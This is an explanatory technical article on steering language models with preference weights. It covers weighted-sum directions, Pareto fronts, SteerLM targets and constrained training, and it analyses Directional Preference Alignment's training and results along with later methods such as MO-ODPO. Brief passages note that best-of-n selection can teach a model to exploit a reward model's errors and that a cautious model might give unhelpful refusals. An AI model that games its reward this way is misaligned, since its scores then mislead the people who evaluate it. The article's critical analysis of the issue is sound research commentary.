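Adding two users' directions gives a direction that ranks responses by the sum of the users' rewards. B's rewards from the two users are 70 and 21.2, which total 91.2, compared with 87.1 for A and 74.7 for C. (Dividing these totals by 1.848 gives the rewards above.) If both users prefer one response to another, the combined direction also ranks it higher, so no other response is better for both users than the top-ranked one. B is a fair compromise here because it is both users' second choice. With hundreds of responses, the top-ranked one could be far down both users' own rankings.

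Adding rewards also counts a point from one user as equal to a point from another, and giving every direction the same length doesn't justify this. The first user's rewards for these responses range over 30 points and the second's over about 18, so the first user has more influence on the total. If another user with ⟨1, 0⟩ joins them, the angle of the sum becomes −14.6° and all three get A. The user who wanted a short answer is outvoted, much as with a single reward score. Adding directions makes sense for people who have to share one answer, but it can't replace separate settings.

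Rescaling the sum to length 1 discards information about how much the users agree. Two identical directions add up to a length of 2, while two opposite ones cancel to zero. Suppose one user has the direction ⟨0.1, 0.995⟩ and wants long answers, and another has ⟨0.1, −0.995⟩ and wants short ones. Their sum is ⟨0.2, 0⟩, and its short length is the only sign that they disagree. Rescaling turns it into ⟨1, 0⟩, the direction of someone who cares only about helpfulness, even though both users care mostly about answer length.

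A single user can adjust a setting by adding to it. Adding ⟨0, −0.5⟩ to ⟨1, 0⟩ and rescaling gives ⟨0.894, −0.447⟩, at −26.6°, and the answer changes from A to B. The weight on helpfulness also drops, though the user did not change it, because a fixed length makes every weight relative to the others. The same happens with more attributes. If a user with ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ adds a weight of 1 on safety, the result after rescaling is ⟨0.566, −0.424, 0.707⟩. Helpfulness still counts for four thirds as much as brevity, but safety now counts for more than either.

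### Scaling a direction, and when strength matters

Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every reward ten times as large and leaves the ranking unchanged. With ⟨8, −6⟩, B beats C by 320 to 310. Any positive multiplier preserves the ranking, and a negative one reverses it. Wang and colleagues can therefore set the length to one without losing anything, at least while the system picks the response with the highest reward. But with the length fixed, a user can't ask for the same trade-off more strongly. Someone who wants "much shorter" responses rather than "slightly shorter" ones has to turn the direction further.

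Scale does matter when training includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. Multiplying the weights by $c$ then has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, just as with a single reward. (The best solution contains the factor $e^{R/\beta}$, so adding two rewards multiplies the corresponding factors, which some later methods exploit.)

Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, the direction is ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ and $\beta$ is 10. The columns give the trained model's probabilities when both weights in the direction are multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

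| Response | Weights × 0.1 | Weights × 1 | Weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 16% | less than 0.01% |
| B | 35% | 44% | 73% |
| C | 34% | 40% | 27% |

The order of preference is the same in each column, but the model stays close to its starting point when the weights are small and concentrates on B when they are large. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights and the strength of the penalty as jointly steering a model, and notes that developers choose both by judgement.

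With a penalty, the way a developer normalises the weights also matters. The weight vectors ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩ and ⟨0.707, 0.707⟩ point in the same direction, but the second makes the reward 1.41 times as large relative to the penalty. A method whose weights sum to one therefore gives users with balanced tastes a shorter weight vector than users who care about a single attribute. If the attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread, scaling the weights to unit length avoids this by making the reward vary by the same amount in every direction.

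### Directions and target scores

A user can also ask for particular scores instead of saying how much each attribute counts. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) put seven attributes in the prompt, each with a score from 0 to 9, such as 6 for quality, 0 for toxicity and 9 for humour. They trained one model on human ratings to predict these scores and used it to label nearly 400,000 conversations. They then fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter language model to reproduce each response from its prompt and labels. Finally, they had this model generate new responses with quality set to 9, and trained it further on those responses, labelled with the scores the predictor gave them rather than the scores requested. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the format for a comparison baseline, a model fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations that reads a list of attributes and levels.

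Wang and colleagues object that such targets may be out of reach, such as a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is both very helpful and very short. A model trained this way learns what responses with given labels look like, but its training data may contain none with those labels for such a prompt, and Wang and colleagues warn that its output may then be uncontrolled. In the example with A, B and C, a user might request a helpfulness of 80 and a verbosity of 15. B is the nearest response, about 27 points away, but SteerLM doesn't train the model to find the nearest response. The model might write something like A, which matches the helpfulness, or like C, which matches the verbosity.

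Targets can be inaccurate even when they are attainable. Dong and colleagues gave their model 100 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour and scored the responses with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1. As the requested toxicity rose through 0, 3, 6 and 9, the average score rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Every step was in the right direction, but more than half of the total increase came with the first. Asking for the highest possible toxicity still produced responses that the classifier rated as mostly harmless. (The labels and the classifier use different scales, so we shouldn't expect a 9 to become 0.9.)

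The researchers tested humour with only two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or below, so the setting determined whether it did the task at all.

The creators of *HelpSteer2* acknowledge that the original method does nothing explicit to make responses match the requested values. Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from a SteerLM model and trains it towards the ones that a reward model considers likely to have the requested attributes. By Bayes' rule, the ideal it aims for is

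$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the list of requested values. This should improve accuracy for attainable requests, but it doesn't remove the problem that Wang and colleagues describe. If no response could have the values in $a$, the right-hand side is zero for every $y$ and the formula has no solution. In practice a reward model gives every rating at least a tiny probability, so training favours the responses for which the requested ratings are least improbable. That is at least a defined answer, though the user may not like it.

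A direction never sets an unattainable target, because in any finite set of responses at least one has the highest weighted-sum reward. Wang and colleagues call this a feasibility guarantee. It is correct, but a system can satisfy it without giving users much control. Their comparison of methods credits PPO and DPO with the same guarantee, although neither lets the user control the attributes at all. Their experiments also don't show how much damage unattainable targets do. They tested SteerLM with five levels of verbosity, each paired with the highest helpfulness recorded in UltraFeedback at that level. Some of these pairs may have been unattainable for some prompts, but the reported averages don't separate those prompts from the rest.

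The guarantee also does not fix the level of any attribute. With ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, the user gets a verbosity of 40 for this prompt and might get 5 for a question with a one-word answer. Someone reading on a small screen may need a verbosity below 20, which a numerical target would express directly. For this prompt, that user has to turn the direction past −38.7° to get C, the short answer. If C's helpfulness were 40 instead of 50, the switch would come at −50.2°, outside the range that DPA used, and no permitted direction would produce C.

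Another weakness of targets is that they can select a response even when a better one is available. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a helpfulness of 60 and a verbosity of 45. B dominates D because it is both more helpful and shorter, and no direction between 0° and −45° would select D. But a user who guesses at targets of 60 and 45 gets D and never learns that B was possible. To set targets well, a user has to know what is achievable for each prompt. Choosing a good direction instead requires knowing the exchange rate between attributes, such as how many points of helpfulness one point of verbosity is worth. This is also difficult, but the user can work it out without knowing the available answers.

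### Balanced answers that no weights select

Take three responses scored on helpfulness and brevity, with more being better on both: (90, 10), (10, 90) and (45, 45). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, and a user who wants a reasonable amount of each might well choose the balanced one. No set of non-negative weights will select it. For weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the average reward of the two extreme responses is

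$$\tfrac{1}{2}(90w_1 + 10w_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10w_1 + 90w_2) = 50(w_1 + w_2)$$

At least one of the extremes must score this much or more, while the balanced response scores only $45(w_1 + w_2)$. Equal weights, which look like a request for balance, produce a tie between the two extremes, and any small difference between the weights breaks the tie in favour of one of them. The user could get the balanced response only by giving both attributes negative weights, which means asking for less helpfulness and less brevity.

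If the balanced response scored 55 on both attributes, it would win for every angle between about 38° and 52°. Below 50 it would never win, because the straight line between the two extremes passes through (50, 50), and weighted sums find only points on or beyond such lines. *Decision Methods and Models* calls the others unsupported solutions. Das and Dennis state that weighted sums reach all parts of the Pareto front only if the front is convex, meaning that it bulges outwards with no dents. B could win in the earlier example because it lay outside the line between A and C. With a verbosity of 55 instead of 40, it would have fallen inside the line, and turning the direction would have switched the answer directly from A to C.

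Wang and colleagues justify the weighted sum by saying that different weights cover a significant area of the Pareto front. They don't claim that the weights cover all of it, and Han Zhao, a co-author of the DPA paper, had already helped show why that stronger claim fails. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-layer linear network that learns several prediction tasks through one shared layer. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and any weights lead to that solution. If it has fewer, doing better on one task can mean doing worse on another.

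Hu and colleagues analysed the two extreme cases, a layer with a single unit and a layer with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, where no choice of weights can reach them. Under some technical assumptions, they also found an exact condition for weighted sums to cover the whole front. In a simple random model of a one-unit network, the probability of meeting that condition shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

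Hu and colleagues tested this on data from a robot arm, with three torques to predict and a one-unit shared layer. In 100,000 training runs with random task weights, the solutions clustered around the corners and edges of the front, where the network predicts one or two torques well and neglects the rest. Two algorithms designed to find balanced solutions reached points in the middle. The proof and the experiment concern linear networks that share their inputs, so they don't show how dented a language model's front is. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments with larger networks in which well-tuned weighted sums matched the specialised algorithms, and they call for a theory to explain this.

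Choosing between responses at random partly solves this problem. If a system tosses a coin between (90, 10) and (10, 90), its average scores are (50, 50), better than the balanced response on both attributes. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that a network that chooses at random between two others has an average loss on the straight line between theirs. Random mixing therefore fills in the dents in the front, so weighted sums can reach every point on the front of averages. Language models already choose their words at random, so in principle they can mix styles of answer in this way without an added mechanism.

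The user, however, reads one answer at a time, and with the coin toss every answer is either nearly useless or far too long. Suppose the user judges an answer by the worse of its two scores. The balanced response then gets 45, and each of the random answers gets 10. If we averaged the coin toss's scores across answers before taking the worse one, it would get 50 and look like the better system. Wang and colleagues' validation results are averages over 2,000 prompts for each direction, so a point in the middle of their front could come from medium answers or from a mixture of long and short ones.

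With a penalty for straying from the reference model, the trained model still writes the balanced response sometimes. Suppose the reference model writes the three responses equally often, $\beta$ is 10 and the direction is ⟨0.707, 0.707⟩. The trained model then writes each extreme 40% of the time and the balanced response 20%, which is less often than before training. To favour the balanced response, a method needs a reward that isn't a weighted sum, such as the non-linear utilities of UC-MOA, a later method.

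### Minimum requirements

A user who needs at least 40 points on both attributes can simply say so, and (45, 45) is the only response that qualifies. Dhillon and colleagues build such requirements into training. They point out that developers who want summaries of under 100 words often try some weights, look at the lengths, adjust the weights and try again. In their method the developer states the limits, and the model learns its main task while meeting them:

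$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)] \ge b_i \;\text{ for every attribute } i$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary next-token loss on example responses and $b_i$ is the minimum for attribute $i$. A logarithmic barrier enforces the limits. This is an added penalty that stays small while a requirement has room to spare and grows steeply near the limit. Its effect during training is that of a weight on attribute $i$ equal to

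$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(s_i,\, \mu^2)}$$

where $s_i$ is the amount by which the average exceeds the minimum, $k$ is the number of requirements, and $\mu$ shrinks as training goes on. With two requirements and $\mu = 0.1$, an average one point above its minimum gives a weight of 0.05, and an average at or below the minimum gives a weight of 5. So the method still uses weights, but training sets them, and they fade once the model meets the requirement. A fixed weight would keep pushing for more.

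Requirements can also specify a middle amount by setting a lower and an upper limit, which no direction can do. A user can give length a positive or a negative weight, but neither means "between 75 and 100 tokens". Using two rewards, one for length and one for its opposite, doesn't help, because equal weights cancel and unequal ones favour one extreme. Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with ten different length ranges. Without limits, its responses averaged 121.6 tokens. With a range of 75 to 100 they averaged 88.2, and with 75 to 87.5 they averaged 82.9. All ten averages fell within their ranges, and the models predicted the example responses almost as well as they did without limits. Seven models with different minimums for helpfulness and harmlessness also met their requirements.

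These limits apply to averages, so the coin toss problem returns. A system that alternates between (90, 10) and (10, 90) averages 50 on both attributes and so meets a minimum average of 40, although every answer falls below 40 on one of them. Dhillon and colleagues describe two stricter forms. One requires every response to reach the minimum, which they consider difficult to achieve in practice. The other requires a response to reach it with a given probability, such as 90%. The coin toss fails this second requirement because each attribute reaches 40 only half the time. They note that this probability is itself the average of a score that is 1 when a response reaches the minimum and 0 when it doesn't, so the same training method could handle it. Their experiments used only limits on average attribute scores.

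Requirements, like targets, can be unattainable. For example, none of A, B and C has a helpfulness of at least 75 and a verbosity of at most 20. Dhillon and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model for each set of limits, whereas DPA trains one model for all directions. A user of a DPA model could still apply a strict limit afterwards, by generating several responses, discarding those that violate it and ranking the rest by the direction. With a limit of 20 on verbosity, this would select C even for the user with ⟨1, 0⟩. The user would also find out if no response met the limit.

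## How Directional Preference Alignment trains one model to follow a direction

A user of the released DPA model sets a direction by writing two whole numbers in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. The wording is in the model card from RLHFlow, the project through which Wang and colleagues shared their code and models. The prompt asks for a helpful, respectful, honest and harmless assistant, and then adds a sentence with the weights. For an angle of −15° it reads:

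`Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness*97 + verbosity*-26`

The numbers are the cosine and sine of the angle (0.966 and −0.259), multiplied by 100 and rounded. Rounding means the direction's length is no longer exactly one, but 97 and −26 still point to within a hundredth of a degree of −15°. There are about 100 such pairs between 0° and −45°, so a user can turn the direction in steps of roughly half a degree. The paper's example uses the decimals 0.8 and −0.6 instead.

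DPA adds no layers or inputs to the network, so the weights enter the model as numerals in the prompt text. The model doesn't calculate the rating mentioned in the prompt. Only the reward model can score a response, and it isn't used after training. The language model therefore has to learn from examples what sort of answer goes with "97" and "-26", and nothing in its design ensures that 96 will have nearly the same effect as 97.

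The published examples show how large the effect can be. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the DPA model summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in two sentences totalling 140 characters, while a DPO model used 869 characters. The model card has another, five-paragraph summary of the play, written at −15°, that is about nine times as long as the two-sentence one and also longer than the DPO model's. The developers picked these single responses as illustrations, and the two requests differ slightly in wording.

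### The training loop

Wang and colleagues train the model to maximise the weighted-sum reward, averaged over prompts and directions:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P_v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v)} \big[\, v^\top r(x,y) \,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v)$ is the model's distribution of responses given the prompt $x$ and the direction $v$, and $P_v$ is the distribution of directions among the developers' intended users.

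PPO could pursue this objective, but Wang and colleagues considered it unstable, demanding of GPU memory and hard to tune. They chose rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Meta had used for its Llama 2 models. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a direction at random.
2. Put the direction in the system prompt and have the current model write several responses.
3. Score each response with the reward model and combine its scores using the direction's weights.
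4. Keep the response with the highest reward and discard the others.
5. After repeating this for many prompts and directions, fine-tune a model on the responses kept, each with its own direction in the system prompt.

The new model then writes the responses for the next round. The fine-tuning in step 5 is ordinary next-token training, which minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x, v, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

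where $y^*$ is the response kept and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. (The paper's formula for this step averages the probability of a response instead of its logarithm, but the text describes the usual loss.) The model never sees a score or a rejected response.

The numerals gain a meaning because different directions can select different responses. Suppose the candidates are responses A, B and C from the previous section, each of which had the highest reward for a different direction. The training data will then contain the same prompt three times, with different numerals and a different answer each time. Without using the numerals, the model could only spread its probability over all three answers. Using them improves its predictions and lowers the loss, so training teaches the model to use them. If the same response had the highest reward for every direction, the numerals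 would not help predict the answer, and the model would not learn to use them.

The objective has no KL penalty, but selection limits how far the model can drift in one round, a limit that PPO without a penalty lacks. When training keeps only the best of 16 responses, a response can be at most 16 times as common among those kept as among the candidates, however high its score. A response that the current model would almost never write therefore stays rare for at least another round.

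### Settings and the reasons for them

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Supervised checkpoint of Zephyr-β |
| Training directions | Angles drawn uniformly between −45° and 0° |
| Candidates in round 1 | 80 per prompt, from a SteerLM model |
| Candidates in rounds 2 to 4 | 16 for each of 5 directions per prompt |
| Prompts | Two separate halves of UltraFeedback, used in turn |
| Original UltraFeedback responses | About 15% of the training data |
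| Fine-tuning | 2 passes over the data, batches of 64, learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
| Training cost | About 60 GPU-hours per round on eight A6000 cards |

Zephyr-β's developers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200K, a set of conversations, and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues took the fine-tuned model from before the DPO stage and applied DPA to UltraFeedback, so that comparing the result with Zephyr-β would compare DPA with DPO from the same starting point. An automatically generated field in the DPA model card lists a different starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The paper is the better authority, and the code repository, RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), gives the same starting model as the paper.

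The angles range from −45° to 0°. The upper limit is 0° because helpfulness was already linked to length, so positive weights on verbosity seemed unnecessary. At −45°, a point of brevity is worth as much as a point of helpfulness. A much lower limit would cause problems, because at −90° only brevity counts and the ideal response is nearly empty.

In the objective, $P_v$ represents what real users want, but the uniform distribution of angles is a convenience. Wang and colleagues collected no data on which trade-offs users would choose. If most people wanted directions near −10°, more than half of the training would go to directions beyond −20° that few would use. An advantage of the uniform distribution is that it gives rare preferences within the range the same weight as common ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes averaging over a fixed distribution as still the standard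 choice, and proposes an adversarial distribution instead.

The first round needs a different source of responses because the Zephyr checkpoint has not been trained to follow preference weights. Its responses for ⟨1, 0⟩ and ⟨0.707, −0.707⟩ would come from nearly the same distribution, and few of them might suit the extremes. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a SteerLM model and used it to generate 80 responses to each prompt for various helpfulness and verbosity targets. SteerLM handles unattainable targets poorly, but this hardly matters here because better candidates are selected over poor responses.

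From the second round on, the DPA model from the previous round generates the candidate responses, again 80 per prompt, with 16 for each of five directions. Each direction's winner is the response with the highest reward among its 16. If a round used every prompt in its half of UltraFeedback (about 31,000), the model would generate about 2.5 million responses and about 155,000 would be kept. Choosing each winner from all 80 would have required no more generation or scoring, since only the weights on the reward scores differ between directions, and it could have raised the winners' rewards but not lowered them. But the same response might then have won for several directions, making the training examples less distinct.

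Wang and colleagues split the prompts into two halves so that the model would write candidates only for prompts it had not trained on and couldn't repeat memorised answers. They trained the SteerLM model on one half and had it respond to prompts from the other. The first DPA model learned from those responses and then wrote candidates for the first half, and later rounds continued to alternate. Every round restarted fine-tuning from the Zephyr checkpoint, so each model had trained on only one half. Without the restart, a model would have trained on both halves by the end of the second round, leaving no fresh prompts for the third. Each round therefore passes on only the text of its responses to the next.

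Wang and colleagues included the original UltraFeedback responses to limit the alignment tax, the loss of knowledge and skills that often accompanies preference training. InstructGPT and Llama 2 had used the same remedy. Wang and colleagues give reasons for most of these settings but report no experiments that vary them one at a time, so we can't tell from their paper how much the restart, the 15% or the number of candidates contributes. The four rounds took only about 240 GPU-hours, or 30 hours on eight GPUs.

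### What selecting the best of 16 gains

If the rewards of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds less than the one before. The average is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean for the best of 8, 2.07 for the best of 32, and about 2.4 for the best of 80. Sixteen is a reasonable compromise when every extra candidate takes the same compute to generate.

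The direction determines how this gain divides between the attributes. Suppose that helpfulness and verbosity both have a standard deviation of 10 points among the candidates and a correlation of 0.26, as in HelpSteer's ratings. Suppose also that the model's responses don't yet depend on the weights, so the candidates have the same distribution for every direction. The table gives the average change from the typical candidate to the best of 16.

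| Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0⟩ | +17.7 | +4.6 |
| ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ | +13.1 | −8.0 |
| ⟨0.707, −0.707⟩ | +10.7 | −10.7 |

Selection alone thus separates the training examples for the two end directions by 7 points of helpfulness and 15 of verbosity. Once the model has learned to use the numerals, its candidates already differ between directions before selection, and selection widens the difference.

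Repeating the process increases the reward further. If a model imitated its best-of-16 responses perfectly, choosing the best of 16 from the new model would be equivalent to choosing the best of 256 from the old one, which raises the average reward by about 2.8 standard deviations. The second round would therefore add about one standard deviation to the 1.77 from the first, and later rounds would add less. These figures describe an ideal case, since a real model imitates imperfectly and its rewards may not be normally distributed.

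Selecting the highest-scoring of the 16 responses favours both good responses and ones the reward model has overrated. If the scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the user's own judgement, a gain of 1.77 standard deviations in the scores would bring an average gain of only 1.06 standard deviations in what the user cares about. The rest would come from the reward model's errors, which fine-tuning would then teach to the model.

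### Results with the reward model as judge

In the main test, Wang and colleagues ran the DPA model on 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, using ten evenly spaced directions between 0° and −45°. (In the paper, the last direction has a positive weight on verbosity, apparently by mistake.) The model wrote two responses for each prompt and direction, and the reward model scored them for helpfulness and verbosity. Averaging the scores over the prompts gave one point per direction, and the ten points form an empirical Pareto front for each round of training.

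The paper compares DPA with the Zephyr checkpoint it started from and two other models built on that checkpoint, the finished DPO model and a SteerLM model trained on UltraFeedback. The checkpoint and the DPO model take no preference weights, so each contributes one point. The SteerLM model was tested at five levels of verbosity. From the first round on, DPA's front dominated all three, meaning that for every result from another model, some direction gave DPA answers that were at least as helpful on average and no more verbose. Each round's front also dominated the previous round's.

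The paper plots these results but doesn't give the underlying numbers. The plot's axis marks run from 62.5 to 80 for helpfulness and from 40 to 55 for verbosity. Twenty points equal one level on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, so all the models and directions in the plot fall within roughly one level of verbosity. On average, changing the direction therefore affects the verbosity score much less than the two summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* might suggest.

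This is good evidence that the model responds to the numerals on prompts it has not seen, since the ten directions would otherwise give the same result. It is weaker evidence that the responses are better than those of the other models, because the reward model that scored them had also chosen the training examples. Scores should rise from round to round whether the answers improve or the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. The comparison also puts Zephyr-β at a disadvantage, because its developers trained it on preferences derived from GPT-4's ratings and never optimised it for this reward model.

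The comparison also treats shorter answers as better, although DPO training didn't target brevity. A developer who wanted shorter answers from Zephyr-β would probably start by adding "be concise" to its prompt, but Wang and colleagues ran it only with its standard prompt. They also didn't test rewarded soups. The results therefore don't show that numerical weights control length better than a written instruction does, or that one DPA model gives better trade-offs than a blend of specialised models.

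### Results with GPT-4 Turbo as judge

Wang and colleagues also tested the DPA model from the fourth round on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark has 805 prompts, each with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The judge compares each new response with the reference answer, and a model's score is its win rate. They tested the model with several directions and plotted the win rates against average response length.

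DPA did better than SteerLM, but it didn't clearly dominate as it had in the first test, and Wang and colleagues describe it as only competitive with DPO. The plot's axes run from 5% to 12% for win rate and from 400 to 1,800 for average length. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gap of a point or two between models could easily be due to chance.

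Wang and colleagues suggest that the two tests disagree because their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences. They write that fitting the reward model closely doesn't guarantee a good result with another judge. This explanation is plausible, but it is a considerable concession. DPA's helpfulness score comes from ratings by GPT-4, which is closely related to GPT-4 Turbo. If the advantage disappears between two such similar judges, we can't assume that human readers would see it.

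Part of the disagreement may simply come from how the two tests treat length. The first test gave DPA credit for brevity. In AlpacaEval, a model judge only picks the better answer, and AlpacaEval's creators had found that their judges favour long answers. A DPA model given the direction ⟨0.707, −0.707⟩ is meant to answer briefly, but the judge isn't told to reward brevity. AlpacaEval can therefore show whether following a direction lowers general quality, but not whether a user who wanted that direction would be satisfied. Testing that would require giving the judge the same weights as the model or asking users directly. Wang and colleagues report no human evaluation.

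### Adding a third attribute

The main experiments cover only helpfulness and verbosity, although the reward model has ten outputs. An appendix adds harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model, adding BeaverTails-30K to its data, a dataset in which three people judge whether each response is safe. They then ran three rounds of DPA on Gemma-2B, a smaller open model from Google. The weight on harmlessness was never negative and always below the weight on helpfulness.

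The test used prompts from RewardBench and compared each DPA response with that of a DPO model built on the same checkpoint. Using a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to pick the winner avoids the main weakness of the first test. The table gives DPA's win rates in percent at seven directions, all with a weight of zero on verbosity, and 50% means the two models are level.

| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
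|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 49.9 | 63.9 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 44.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 65.6 |
| 0.92 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 65.9 |
| 0.97 | 0.26 | 45.9 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 66.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these figures that DPA matches or beats DPO for some directions. This is true of the first row. In most of the other rows, DPA does better than DPO on safety but worse on chat and reasoning.

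The table gives little sign that the weights control the model's behavior. The safety win rate is lowest where harmlessness has the most weight, and nearly 3 points higher where it has none. The chat results are best where the helpfulness weight is smallest, and fall by almost 12 points at the next setting. DPA beats DPO on safety for every direction, so the training as a whole seems to have made the model safer in the judge's view, but users can't adjust that improvement with the weight.

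The test may understate how well the direction controls the model, because the judge scores overall quality. If a model grew more cautious as the harmlessness weight rose, the judge might score it lower for unhelpful refusals. Average harmlessness scores at each direction would help settle this, but the appendix doesn't include them. Gemma-2B is also much smaller than Mistral-7B and may be worse at learning what the numerals mean.

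More attributes would also make training harder. With two attributes, five random directions cover a 45° arc fairly densely, at an average of one every 9°. A grid with five settings for each additional attribute would need 25 directions for three attributes and almost two million for ten. A model that learns a general rule for using the weights wouldn't need training on every combination, but the experiments don't show whether a DPA model learns one.

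### Directions outside the trained range

The trained range covers an eighth of the full circle of directions. The model card advises users not to set the helpfulness weight below 71, which corresponds to 45° on either side of pure helpfulness. It doesn't warn against positive weights on verbosity, and the repository's examples include ⟨0, 1⟩, which requests verbosity alone and is 90° from the nearest direction in the training data.

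*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released model with positive weights on verbosity, at eight angles from 10° to 45°. It compared two ways of choosing from five responses. The baseline generated all five for the requested direction, while the paper's own method generated one for each of five neighbouring directions, up to 30° away. Both kept the response with the highest reward for the requested direction. If the model followed unfamiliar directions well, using neighbouring ones should bring little advantage.

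GPT-4o-mini judged the results, with the intended weights included in its instructions. On UltraFeedback prompts, the neighbours' response won 55.1% of the time at 10° and 69.1% at 45°. On HelpSteer2 prompts, human raters judged only two of the angles and preferred the neighbours' response 50.6% of the time at 20° and 72.1% at 45°. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found smaller differences. On HelpSteer prompts, it preferred the neighbours' response 54.9% of the time at 10° and 52.2% at 45°, so the win rate did not increase with the angle.

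Mao and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less reliable as a request moves away from its training. That may well be right, but their results could also have other explanations. For example, five different prompts may produce a more varied set of candidates than one prompt repeated five times. A request at 45° and its neighbours, which lie between 15° and 75°, all fall outside the trained range. They also ran the test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has no trained range because it was never trained on numerical directions. On HelpSteer2 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, its win rate rose from 52.1% to 94.3%, while DPA's rose from 54.9% to 68.8%.

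Both methods also chose their responses using the wrong verbosity score. Mao and colleagues took it from the sixth output of DPA's reward model, but that output is UltraFeedback's overall score, and RLHFlow lists verbosity fifth. The selection therefore combined two measures of quality and ignored length, even for requests that put as much weight on verbosity as on helpfulness. The judges knew what the user wanted, so their verdicts are still informative, but the experiment doesn't measure how well DPA carries out a request for longer answers. A direct test would plot the correct verbosity score, or response length, against the angle on both sides of zero.

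## Later methods that write preference weights into the prompt

DPA's developers fixed the range of directions in advance, drew angles uniformly from it and trained only on the best response in each batch. Later methods still put the user's preferences in the prompt but change what the prompt contains, how the model learns from its responses, or which weights it is trained on. Most allow only non-negative weights, so users can't ask for less of an attribute. The tests pair conflicting attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the papers that introduced these methods included a DPA model in its main comparisons, so we can't tell how much better they are than DPA.

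### Rewards-in-Context and Controllable Preference Optimization

Two of these methods came out in February 2024, the same month as DPA. One of them, Rewards-in-Context, puts a target score for each attribute in the prompt, much as SteerLM does. Training starts by scoring existing responses with reward models and fine-tuning a language model to reproduce each response from its prompt and scores. The model then writes new responses, and fine-tuning continues on those with high scores. Users can still state weights, which a separate formula converts into target scores, but the range of each reward must be known in advance.

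Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, tracked the method's results over three passes through a summarisation dataset. Its front spread out well after the first pass but didn't improve with more training. They suspect supervised fine-tuning is the cause, since it teaches a model to imitate responses with given scores but does little to train it to exceed those scores.

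Controllable Preference Optimization also puts the desired level of each attribute in the prompt, and trains the model with a variant of DPO. Gupta and colleagues point out that the method needs a score on every attribute for every training response. Such data is scarce, because datasets about helpfulness and datasets about harmlessness usually contain different responses.

### MO-ODPO: learning from two fresh responses

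Gupta and colleagues' own method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), needs neither target scores nor data labelled on every attribute. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw weights at random, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and write them in front of the prompt.
2. Have the current model write two responses.
3. Score both responses with a separate reward model for each attribute. These models see the prompt without the weights.
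4. Label the response with the higher weighted-sum reward as preferred, and apply the DPO loss to the pair.

DPA discards the losing responses, whereas MO-ODPO also trains the model to make them less probable. Suppose one response scores 0.3 higher than the other on helpfulness and 0.1 lower on harmlessness. It wins when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.25 and loses when the weight is below that. The training data therefore contains similar pairs with opposite labels, and only the weights in the prompt explain the difference. If one response is better on both attributes, it wins at any weights, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair.

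Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on dialogue, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarising Reddit posts, with rewards for summary quality and factual agreement with the post. They ran each method at 11 settings, from all the weight on one attribute to all the weight on the other. On both tasks, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups (which blends the parameters of single-attribute models) and a prompt-conditioned model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

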